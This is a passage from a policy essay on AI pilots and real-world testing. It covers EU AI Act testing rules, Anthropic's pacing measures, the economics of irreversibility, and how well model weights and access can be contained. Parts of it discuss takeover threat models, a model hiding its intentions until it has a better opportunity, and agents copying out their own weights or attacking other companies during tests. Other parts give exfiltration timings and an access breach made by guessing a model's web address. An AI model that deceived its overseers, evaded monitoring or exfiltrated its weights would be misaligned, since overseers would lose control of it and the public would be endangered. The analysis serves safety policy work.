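A defender of the Act can reply that regulators don't have to accept the permissions a developer asks for. A regulator could approve the hiring agent only if it drafts emails for a recruiter to send, or writes only to addresses that participants have supplied for the purpose. It could also require the agent to work on a copy of the applicant database until a person approves the changes. With these limits, the reversal clause makes sense again, because a person must act before the agent's output reaches anyone outside the test.

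This is a good reply, and it doesn't require a new law. It also gives the regulator something to check, since an inspector can try to make the agent write to a forbidden address. But it works only if the regulator has technical staff who can spot a dangerous permission, and in many countries they will have 30 days to do it.

Narrow permissions also make the test less informative. A trial in which a recruiter approves every message shows how good the drafts are and how often people correct them, but not what the agent does when nobody is checking. If the company later removes the approval step, it starts a new experiment that the old results only partly support. Under Van de Poel's advice on scaling up, the company would widen one permission at a time and check the limits again at each step.

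Article 60a, which lawmakers added in 2026, lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in certain products with their own safety laws, such as cars and aircraft, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*. The developer and the authority must agree on a testing plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. National rules must also include most of Article 60, including its provisions on consent, time limits, inspections and liability, but they may omit its reversal clause.

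Lawmakers dropped the reversibility requirement for some of the systems whose mistakes are hardest to undo, probably for practical reasons. Nobody can undo a self-driving car's braking, and a safety driver may have less than a second to override it. Tests of these systems must also comply with the product's safety law, and national frameworks must ensure a high level of protection for health and safety. Lawmakers may have been right to drop the requirement, but without it these tests depend much more on containment and on preventing accidents.

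### What applies now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They extend Article 60 to more regulated products. The new testing provisions have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*. Article 60 itself began to apply the same day.

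Sandboxes are further behind. Member states now have until August 2027 to open national ones, a year later than originally planned, according to Foxxelabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendments also permit the EU's AI Office to set up its own sandbox.

The main duties for high-risk systems on the market have also been delayed. *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delay as 16 months, to December 2027, for uses such as hiring, and 12 months for regulated products. Until then, a company that formally tests a hiring agent must satisfy Article 60, while a company that puts one on the market does not have to meet the Act's main high-risk requirements. Data protection and employment law apply to both. A careful company may want the evidence from a test anyway, but strict conditions on pilots protect people only if developers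 cannot easily skip the pilot.

Some pilots fall outside these rules. The recitals of the amending regulation appear to list tools that assess public permit applications as an example of systems that are not high-risk. A European city that copied Toronto's pilot, or even gave an agent access to its permit database, might therefore not need a testing plan under Article 60.

### Anthropic's delays and the 14-day wait

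Anthropic applied some of the same thinking to its own work in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects halting AI development completely as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies must slow down enough to develop the technology safely. He wants laws that require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators inside AI companies, and that limit how fast AI can speed up its own development.

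Anthropic had already postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as explaining that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) than it had at the time. Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if it is not satisfied by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, and paused the general release of new ones.

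This is close to what supporters of verified limits ask for, since the next step depends on the state of the safeguards. The delay also helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems. Many may have been trivial, but finding so many suggests that a company can overestimate its defences until it looks for weaknesses. Anthropic will decide for itself whether it has met the standard, although it has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assess its models and safety practices.

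Separately, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a first small step. He suggests that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. The wait is mainly meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build a better one, but it also gives staff time to find faults before the model influences its successor.

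Two weeks is long enough to find faults that appear quickly. The commitment covers only capabilities research, so staff can apparently give the model other work during the wait, and some failures would show up there. How many show up depends on how long they take to detect. If a fault is equally likely to come to light on any given day and takes a week on average, there is an 86% chance of finding it within 14 days. If it takes 90 days on average, the chance is only 14%. By the rule in Gans's model, two weeks without a failure would then lower a 20% probability that the AI model has such a fault to just under 18%.

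Some faults will not appear during the wait because they arise only in work the model is not yet allowed to do. For example, a model might make subtle mistakes in the code that trains its successor. Staff could not see these mistakes until the model started that work, and might not recognise the damage until they had trained and tested the successor. A longer wait would not help much, but a small trial of the model on capabilities research, with people checking every change, might reveal more.

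Most public criticism has been about how little the 14-day wait slows development. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a loss of human control, six waits add only 84 days. Even this figure assumes no progress during each wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, drop that assumption and estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their estimate is lower because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

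Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives similar figures for earlier milestones. Applying the wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. Lifland wants a longer wait but sees some value in practising the technique.

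That may be the best argument for the 14 days. As a pilot of a waiting rule, the measure puts little burden on Anthropic, which can easily reverse it. It could show whether staff can separate capabilities research from other work, which won't be simple. Amodei describes AI's role in building new models as a broad spectrum that starts with mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. But the pilot could not show how companies would behave under a binding 60-day rule, when a rival that broke the rule could gain two months. By Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

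## The case that some harms cannot be tested by trial and error

Trial and error requires errors that people can recover from. Some critics of AI pilots think that people couldn't recover from certain harms, however few users a pilot admits, and that society should learn about these harms in some other way before running a pilot.

### The value of waiting

Economists developed a version of this argument for land use in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can justify restricting it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Clearing a forest cannot be undone, so people who clear it now instead of waiting give up the chance to act on anything they learn in the meantime. That knowledge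 can be valuable. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, mention a wild relative of corn that was found in a remote part of Mexico where development was planned. The plant is perennial, and they guessed that a successful hybrid could save American farmers about $4 billion a year in replanting.

The same reasoning applies to the two-period example. Suppose nobody could withdraw the AI system after a full launch, and the chance of harm is 8% instead of 20%. Each period then brings an expected gain of 10 − 8 = 2, so launching at once is worth 4 and passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if one period of laboratory research would show whether the system is harmful, waiting for the result is worth 0.92 × 10 = 9.2, because society would then launch only a safe system.

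Someone who overlooked the research would value waiting at 2, the expected gain from a launch in period two. The difference, 7.2, is the option value of waiting, which is the gain from being able to learn before committing. Fisher and Krutilla prove that it is never negative. Someone who learns first can choose the best action in each case instead of having to choose one action for every case.

Launching at once is sometimes better than waiting. If the chance of harm were 3%, launching at once would be worth 14 and waiting only 9.7. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) notes that Arrow and Fisher held that irreversibility lowers a project's benefits but does not rule the project out. The original proofs cover only all-or-nothing choices and benefits proportional to scale. Later economists found cases in which the prospect of learning does not favour caution, though *Uncertainty,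 Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that the real exceptions are rare.

For pilots, the important assumption is that the information arrives whether or not anyone builds anything. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some development gets stronger if only development can produce the information, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. But they think this is unusual in conservation, since biologists learn whether a plant has medical uses by studying it, not by clearing its habitat. AI raises questions of both kinds. Developers can find out in a test environment whether a model can break into a well-defended network, but not whether nurses will ignore a model's alarms.

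The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that waiting has no benefit when people cannot resolve their ignorance, and that in a case like global warming the damage grows while they wait.

Even when using a technology would eventually reveal its harms, the information may come too late. Fisher and Krutilla give the example of chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators. Most of the gas escapes only after people have scrapped the appliance, and the skin cancers caused by a thinner ozone layer take longer still to appear. By the time anyone saw the harm, more of it would already be on the way. No one could have tested the gas on an isolated part of the atmosphere, and a pilot with a thousand refrigerators would have appeared successful.

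### Why Acemoglu and Lensman want slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) apply this reasoning to AI across a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, and they call this discovery a disaster. After a disaster, every sector that uses the new technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. They suggest that secondary schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

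Society learns simply by watching years pass without a disaster. In the main example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After ten years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 13%, and after twenty, to about 8%.

A sector should adopt the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > µλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

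The left side is the extra output per year. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with the new technology. It is the product of the probability that a disaster is coming (µ), the yearly rate at which it would arrive (λ), the chance that the sector could not switch back (η) and the total loss the sector would then suffer. That total is the output the old technology would have produced plus the damage (δ) in excess of the new technology's output, added up over all future years. ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

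If every sector could switch back, η and the right side would both be zero. Sectors would adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive, even if a disaster might still occur. The case for delay in this model therefore rests entirely on irreversibility. Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they could do. The least dangerous sectors adopt first, and the others follow as the probability of disaster falls.

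Faster growth in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly, for two reasons. First, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage is proportional to the technology's power, so damage grows faster too. Second, delay loses a smaller share of the benefits when most of them lie far in the future. At their 4% discount rate, a ten-year delay loses about 13% of the present value of the new technology's output if the technology grows at 2.6% a year, but only 2% if it grows at 3.8%.

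In the example, half the sectors could not switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. Under the paper's formula, the technology enters its first sectors sooner at the higher growth rate, after about 9 years instead of 18, because it soon outperforms the old one, but it then spreads more slowly.

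These dates are sensitive to the chosen parameters, so they should not be taken as forecasts. The 60-year figure depends heavily on a growth rate just below the discount rate, which makes permanent losses enormous. The speed of harm also matters: if a disaster took an average of two years to arrive instead of 20, adoption of the slower technology would be complete in under 12 years under the formula. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) also limit the growth result to cases where the damage is large.

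Gans objected that nobody in Acemoglu and Lensman's model learns from use, so it has no place for pilots. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might speed up learning or might add to the risk, and they leave experiments in a few sectors for later work. Their model does imply that planners should begin with uses that could do little damage and that people could give up. Companies may choose a different order because they bear only part of the damage. Disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. One remedy Acemoglu and Lensman suggest is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

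### Learning when errors are permanent

Computer scientists have a similar problem with software that learns by acting. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error. Under that assumption, an algorithm can try every possible behaviour and make up for early losses later, but a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

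A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the learner has no information about which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing the learner only with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up. By that measure, a learner in Hell performs perfectly, since no action there is better than any other.

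Plaut and colleagues add a mentor, such as a surgeon who supervises a surgical robot. Before each decision, their algorithm picks an action and checks whether the mentor has already recommended it in a similar situation. If so, the algorithm normally takes that action. If not, it asks the mentor what to do and does that. This works only if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

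They prove that, as the planned number of decisions grows, the algorithm's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks for help both approach zero. Its total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, also approaches zero, because the algorithm uses a stricter test of similarity for longer runs. So an agent can learn to work mostly alone without first making every mistake itself.

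The guarantee depends on the quality of the mentor, because the algorithm may repeat a mentor's disastrous mistake. It also applies to very long runs of decisions. Ignoring constants, the limit on requests for help over a million decisions is about 3% of decisions if one number describes each situation, but 53% if it takes ten. A permit application has far more than ten relevant features. The algorithm must also recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing system can do, and see everything relevant about its situation. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

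The result supports the familiar precaution that a permit office's agent should ask a clerk about any application unlike those it has handled. It helps less with harms nobody has encountered, because there may be no mentor who knows what to avoid.

### The example with damage that spreads and lasts

The 1% pilot's value of 7.9 depends on perfect locality and reversibility. To relax both assumptions, let L be the share of full-scale damage that a harmful pilot does in period one, and let R be the share of that damage that recurs in period two. A perfectly local 1% pilot has L = 0.01, and a perfectly reversible one has R = 0. The benefits are worth 0.1 in period one and 8 in period two, and the chance of harm is still 20%, so the pilot is worth

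8.1 − 0.2 × 100 × L × (1 + R) = 8.1 − 20L(1 + R)

It is worse than not using the system at all when L(1 + R) is above 0.405.

| Damage in period one (L) | Share that recurs (R) | Value if full-scale damage is 100 | Value if it is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 7.9 | −11.9 |
| 1% | 100% | 7.7 | −31.9 |
| 20% | 50% | 2.1 | −591.9 |
| 30% | 50% | −0.9 | −891.9 |

If the damage is 100, the pilot would be worth running even if a harmful system did 20 times as much damage as its share of users would suggest and half of that damage recurred. Locality and reversibility do not have to be perfect for ordinary harms, and demanding perfection would mean giving up a lot for little protection.

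With damage of 10,000, the limit on L(1 + R) falls to about 0.004, so a pilot on 1% of the population fails even with no spillover and nothing left to repair afterwards. A pilot on 0.1% would be worth about 6 if it still revealed whether the system was harmful, but a smaller pilot usually reveals less. It is also no safer if the damage doesn't depend on the number of users, since one person with access to a dangerous model may be enough to cause it.

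### What a clean pilot proves

Real pilots can also miss a harm. Suppose 1,000 people use a system and none is harmed. If each user's chance of harm is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^1000. This is about 5% when p is 0.3%, so statisticians would call 0.3% the 95% upper limit on p. A higher rate is possible, but the chance of seeing no harm would then be less than 5%.

If 10 million people went on to use the system, harm at the upper limit would reach 30,000 of them. The true number could well be zero, but the planners cannot tell from the pilot. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of pilot users. The planners would need about 3 million users without a single case of harm to bring the limit down to one in a million, which is too many for a limited pilot.

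Even the 0.3% figure holds only if the volunteers resemble later users, staff would notice any harm before the pilot ended, and each user's result is independent of the others. The last condition fails when one fault, such as a bad update from the vendor, affects everybody at once. For such a fault, a year with 1,000 users is closer to one observation than to 1,000. The same calculation with one observation gives an upper limit of 95% a year. That limit is implausibly high, but the reasons for doubting it come from engineering and from experience elsewhere, not from the pilot.

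### Yudkowsky and Soares on the lack of a second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Part of their case, set out in an online supplement, is that nobody can test the crucial system safely. The discussion thread *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces the supplement.

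Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into Before and After. Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. After, it could do both, so it must never try. Developers have to make AI safe Before, with methods that will still work After. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to see whether he could be trusted with a country. Bob may behave well in the town because the townspeople can still throw him out, but he would have very different options with an army.

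Researchers might try to avoid this problem by reading an AI system's internal states, or by tricking it into believing that it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that researchers would need a theory to tell them whether the trick reproduced the real situation, and could not test that theory beforehand. The system may also change as it grows more capable, or build successors that work differently. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as the designers of some space probes did, but argue that those engineers had well-tested theories, which AI researchers lack.

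If they are right, limiting the number of users would not reduce the danger, because it comes from what the system can do. L would be close to 1 for a pilot of any size, and a disaster would leave nobody to act on the results in period two. A pilot without incidents would also prove very little, because an untrustworthy system might behave well while waiting for a better opportunity. If it behaved exactly as a trustworthy system would, the pilot's results would not change the probability of disaster.

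An alignment researcher in the same thread replies that there will be many Bobs, not one. Developers release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and given somewhat more responsibility, much as an employee rises from intern to manager. For the disaster to come without warning, every model would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher finds this very unlikely, expects failures to get larger along the way, and argues that a disaster would happen because people had many chances and missed them all. Another participant adds that a change of conditions may not matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

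Some evidence already supports the claim about warning signs. The OpenAI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 could not have taken over the world, and their failures were easy to see once someone looked. One participant who broadly agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares also concedes that an AI system might attempt a takeover that would probably fail if it expected stronger rivals later.

But a warning helps only if people respond to it properly. Several participants object that developers patch each visible failure without solving the underlying problem. If training removes the misbehaviour that monitors can detect, what remains may be the kind they miss, and falling failure rates would then give a false impression of progress. Even if capabilities grow gradually, one step will produce the first system that could defeat human attempts to control it, and its safeguards will have been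 tested only on less capable systems.

Other critics question the evidence for the book as a whole. A review in Lawfare calls its thesis unproven and lists three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) complains that the argument cannot be falsified. The complaint has some force, because anyone who dismisses all evidence from weaker systems leaves very little that could count against the argument. But not everyone on the book's side dismisses that evidence. When the alignment researcher asked what evidence from current AI would change people's expectations, one sceptic offered two conditions. Either models should almost never fail safety tests within their abilities, or researchers should fully understand how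 GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, works.

Both sides could learn from a test in which developers take a safeguard that worked on one model and apply it unchanged to the next, more capable one. If safeguards regularly failed this test, it would be reckless to rely on them at the step where failure is permanent. If they held up through many generations, the alignment researcher's optimism would look more reasonable, though the last step would still be an extrapolation. Developers can run these tests in the laboratory or in pilots of systems that people can still shut down, so the argument against testing the final system is not a reason to avoid pilots of weaker ones.

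## Whether a model and access to it can be kept in one place

Most users of a commercial AI model have only hosted access, meaning they send requests to servers the developer owns or rents and get answers back. The developer can end a pilot by closing the users' accounts, but this stops people from using the model only if nobody has taken it, or something nearly as good, somewhere else.

| Loss | What outsiders have | What the developer can still switch off |
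|---|---|---|
| Published weights | A full copy, with permission | Its own hosted service and future updates |
| Leaked or stolen weights | A full copy, without permission | The same, plus any copies that websites agree to remove |
| Unauthorised access | The ability to send requests | The access, once someone notices it |
| Imitation | A different model, trained on the first one's answers | The accounts that collect the answers, but not the new model |

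A permit office that buys a service built on a widely sold model adds almost nothing to these risks, because thousands of other customers already use the model. The risks matter much more when a developer gives a new model to only a few organisations because it would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

### Publishing the weights on purpose

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026 and made the weights public on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Moonshot can still close its own service, but it cannot recall downloaded copies, and anyone who has one can train it further.

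A developer in this position has to take precautions before publication. The Next Web reported in October (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*) that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so removing the material reversed only a small part of the increase. Someone with the weights and suitable data could also try to train the missing skill back in.

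Published weights can still make a user's own pilot more local and easier to reverse, even though nobody can withdraw the model once it is published. A city could run the model on its own servers, so that applicants' plans would not go to a vendor and no vendor could change the model halfway through the trial, as CivCheck changed its checks in Seattle. The city could also delete its copy at the end.

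### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with one trillion parameters (also called weights), stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it over a fast but ordinary connection of one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, so a thief could copy it in one evening after the staff went home.

A developer can slow this down by capping the total traffic that leaves the servers holding the weights. At 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes a little over nine days, which gives someone a reasonable chance to notice. Because text is compact, the service could still send about 200 answers per second, each a thousand words long. But the cap has to cover every route out, and it does not stop an employee who can carry out a disk.

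The best-known leak of model weights began with a limited release. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers, approving applications case by case. Approved researchers received the weights themselves. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. The four models had about 118 billion parameters in total. At two bytes each, that is about 235 gigabytes, which takes about half an hour to download at one gigabit per second. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could do nothing about the ones already on people's computers.

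No known disaster followed the LLaMA leak. Programmers soon got the smaller models running on laptops, researchers used them heavily, and that July Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2. Supporters of open release can fairly cite this, but LLaMA was weak by today's standards, so its leak is poor evidence about what would happen if a model that can break into well-defended networks leaked.

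Large models are also harder to use once stolen. A terabyte of weights needs at least 13 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold it. Storing each parameter in half a byte, which loses some accuracy, brings this down to seven. Criminals and governments can buy or rent such machines, so this requirement mainly stops hobbyists. It also limits how many people a thief can serve. A developer with enough warning could ask the companies that rent out chips to watch for the stolen model.

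In the two-period example, the pilot was worthwhile only if its limits had less than about a 20% chance of failing, assuming that an escaped system did its full damage in both periods. That assumption is reasonable for leaked weights, though a little pessimistic given the hardware needed to run them. It is too pessimistic for a stolen login. If outsiders doubled the use of the 1% pilot until the developer shut them out, and the damage then stopped, the pilot would still be worth 7.7, down from 7.9.

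### Grading the security of weights

Supporters of containment argue that developers can protect weights to a known standard. Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed one in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They describe five levels of security, defined by the attacker that a developer could probably stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for an easy target
3. criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders
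4. routine operations by the most capable states
5. those states' top-priority operations

"Securing AI Model Weights" recommends, among its main measures, keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. It predicts that reaching the highest security level will take years of further work.

A scale like this makes "behind verified limits" more precise. A regulator could require level 3 for a model that helps with ordinary crime and level 5 for one that a government would badly want to steal. It could hire professional attackers to check, though the top levels are hard to verify this way because few testers can match the best state hackers. A popular commercial model also runs as many copies in several data centres, some of them owned by cloud companies, so even a closely held model is rarely in one place.

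An agent with access to its own weights and an outside connection might in principle copy the weights out itself, which is another reason to keep weights out of reach of the agents that run on them. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses "escape" to mean that agents attacked other companies during tests, not that any weights left the developers' systems.

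### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale because the model was so capable at hacking. In tests, it found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working attacks that exploited them, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations a head start in finding and fixing such flaws. The Next Web counts 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, plus around 40 other organisations, though some outlets put the whole group at about 40.

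A handful of people in a private online forum reportedly gained access to the model on the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made this public two weeks later, on 21 April, based on an unnamed source, documents its reporters had seen, and screenshots and a live demonstration from the group. A person working for one of Anthropic's contractors was apparently involved, and the group guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named earlier ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the guess drew on information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

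Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". On 22 April it told PYMNTS, in *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, that it had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond its vendors or affected its own systems. These statements leave open when and how the group got in, and how many people were involved. None of the reports suggests that the group obtained the weights.

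The Discord group that got access to Anthropic's Mythos seems to have done little with it. According to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, its members told Bloomberg that they were curious about unreleased models, and they used this one for "building simple websites". They still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

Hosted access limited the damage because Anthropic could close the vendor's connection and leave the group with nothing to run, but someone had to notice the intrusion first. If Anthropic learned of it from Bloomberg, as its statement suggests, detection took around two weeks, which is long enough to send a one-terabyte file about 150 times. The outcome was mild because of what this group wanted. Outsiders with other aims could have used those two weeks to ask the hacking model for a great many attacks, and closing the connection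 would not have deleted the answers.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A simple calculation supports him. If 2,000 people have access, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. With 50 people it is about 5%. A pilot limited to 40 organisations can therefore still carry a high risk of a leak if many people at those organisations have access. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, which is speculation.

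RAND's security levels grade the protection of model weights, so they would not have shown whether access to the model was restricted. A developer could protect its weights against a hostile state and still leave a contractor's login exposed. Anyone checking the limits of a restricted pilot would also have to examine the vendors and test whether the model could be reached at easily guessed web addresses.

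### Why closing an account may not remove the user

Revoking access works well against customers who have given their real names, but less well against people who expect to lose their accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Anthropic's Claude models from countries where the company offers no service. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, but the operator had access again within days.

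One account can serve many people. An account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. According to the same investigation, Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to send Claude almost 300,000 of its customers' requests over ten days. It presented Claude's answers as the work of its own Kimi model, so the customers didn't know they were using an American model. A pilot with loosely checked accounts could likewise have users who are unknown to its planners and unaware of the pilot.

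Anthropic now requires some suspicious customers to verify their identity. Identity checks are expensive and annoying for a service with millions of users. An advantage of starting small is that a pilot with a few dozen participants can verify everyone on the first day.

### Imitation through outputs

Someone who can send requests to a model but has no access to its weights may still be able to reproduce much of what it can do. In distillation, a developer sends many tasks to a strong model, the teacher, and records its answers. The developer then adjusts the weights of another model, the student, to make similar answers more likely. The teacher's written reasoning is especially useful because the student can be trained on the steps as well as the result.

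Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but doing this to a competitor's model is disputed. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). That averages about 1,160 exchanges per account, or fewer than 20 a day over two months. A busy employee might send about that many, so no single account would necessarily have looked unusual.

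By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Some of the increase probably comes from later traffic, and some may come from traffic the first count missed. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool.

A small pilot could not easily supply data on this scale. Suppose a developer admits 50 known participants and allows each 100 requests a day, for a daily total of 5,000. The last column of the table shows how long they would need to match the campaigns that Anthropic described in September, even if all of them worked for the imitator and used their full allowance.

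| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Time needed by the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 83 years |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 13 years |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 6.6 years |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 1.9 years |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 80 days |

Capping use and requiring real identities therefore seem to protect well against large-scale imitation, and better than they do against theft, but the protection is incomplete. Anthropic found in its own research that significant gains are possible with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. A cap of 100 requests is also impractical for agents, which may call the model dozens of times in a single task, and long records of an agent at work are among the things imitators most want.

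Restricting a pilot's subject matter, for example by allowing questions about programming and accounts but blocking those about biology, may not stop a student model trained on its exchanges from gaining dangerous abilities. Anthropic reports that a student can gain such abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either, because it learns to reason better in general. The student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards, though it may pick up some of the teacher's other traits through the data.

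Safeguards can still discourage an imitator. Zhipu tried to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protection. One developer's precautions therefore partly shift the problem to another, and a cautious pilot achieves less if a rival sells a similar model to anyone who can pay.

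### How far to trust the accusations

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in this story. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic agrees about the technique. Its complaint is about the fake accounts and the scale, and calling distillation normal does not answer that. (In September Anthropic accused SenseTime too, of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.)

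OpenAI and Google also warned about model cloning in 2026, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory that September, calling distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy.

The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so some of the agencies' details may be wrong. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much of a student model's ability came from them. Large-scale imitation probably took place, but it is much less certain how far behind these companies would be without it.

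The agencies advise developers to subtly alter a model's answers when they suspect a user is trying to copy the model. In a pilot, if the developer suspected the wrong participant, that person would get worse answers without knowing why, and the planners might attribute the faults to the model.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If they are right, and if K3.1 Pro builds on K3, some of that hosted model's capabilities are now in a file that anyone can download. Anthropic could close every account involved without affecting that file.

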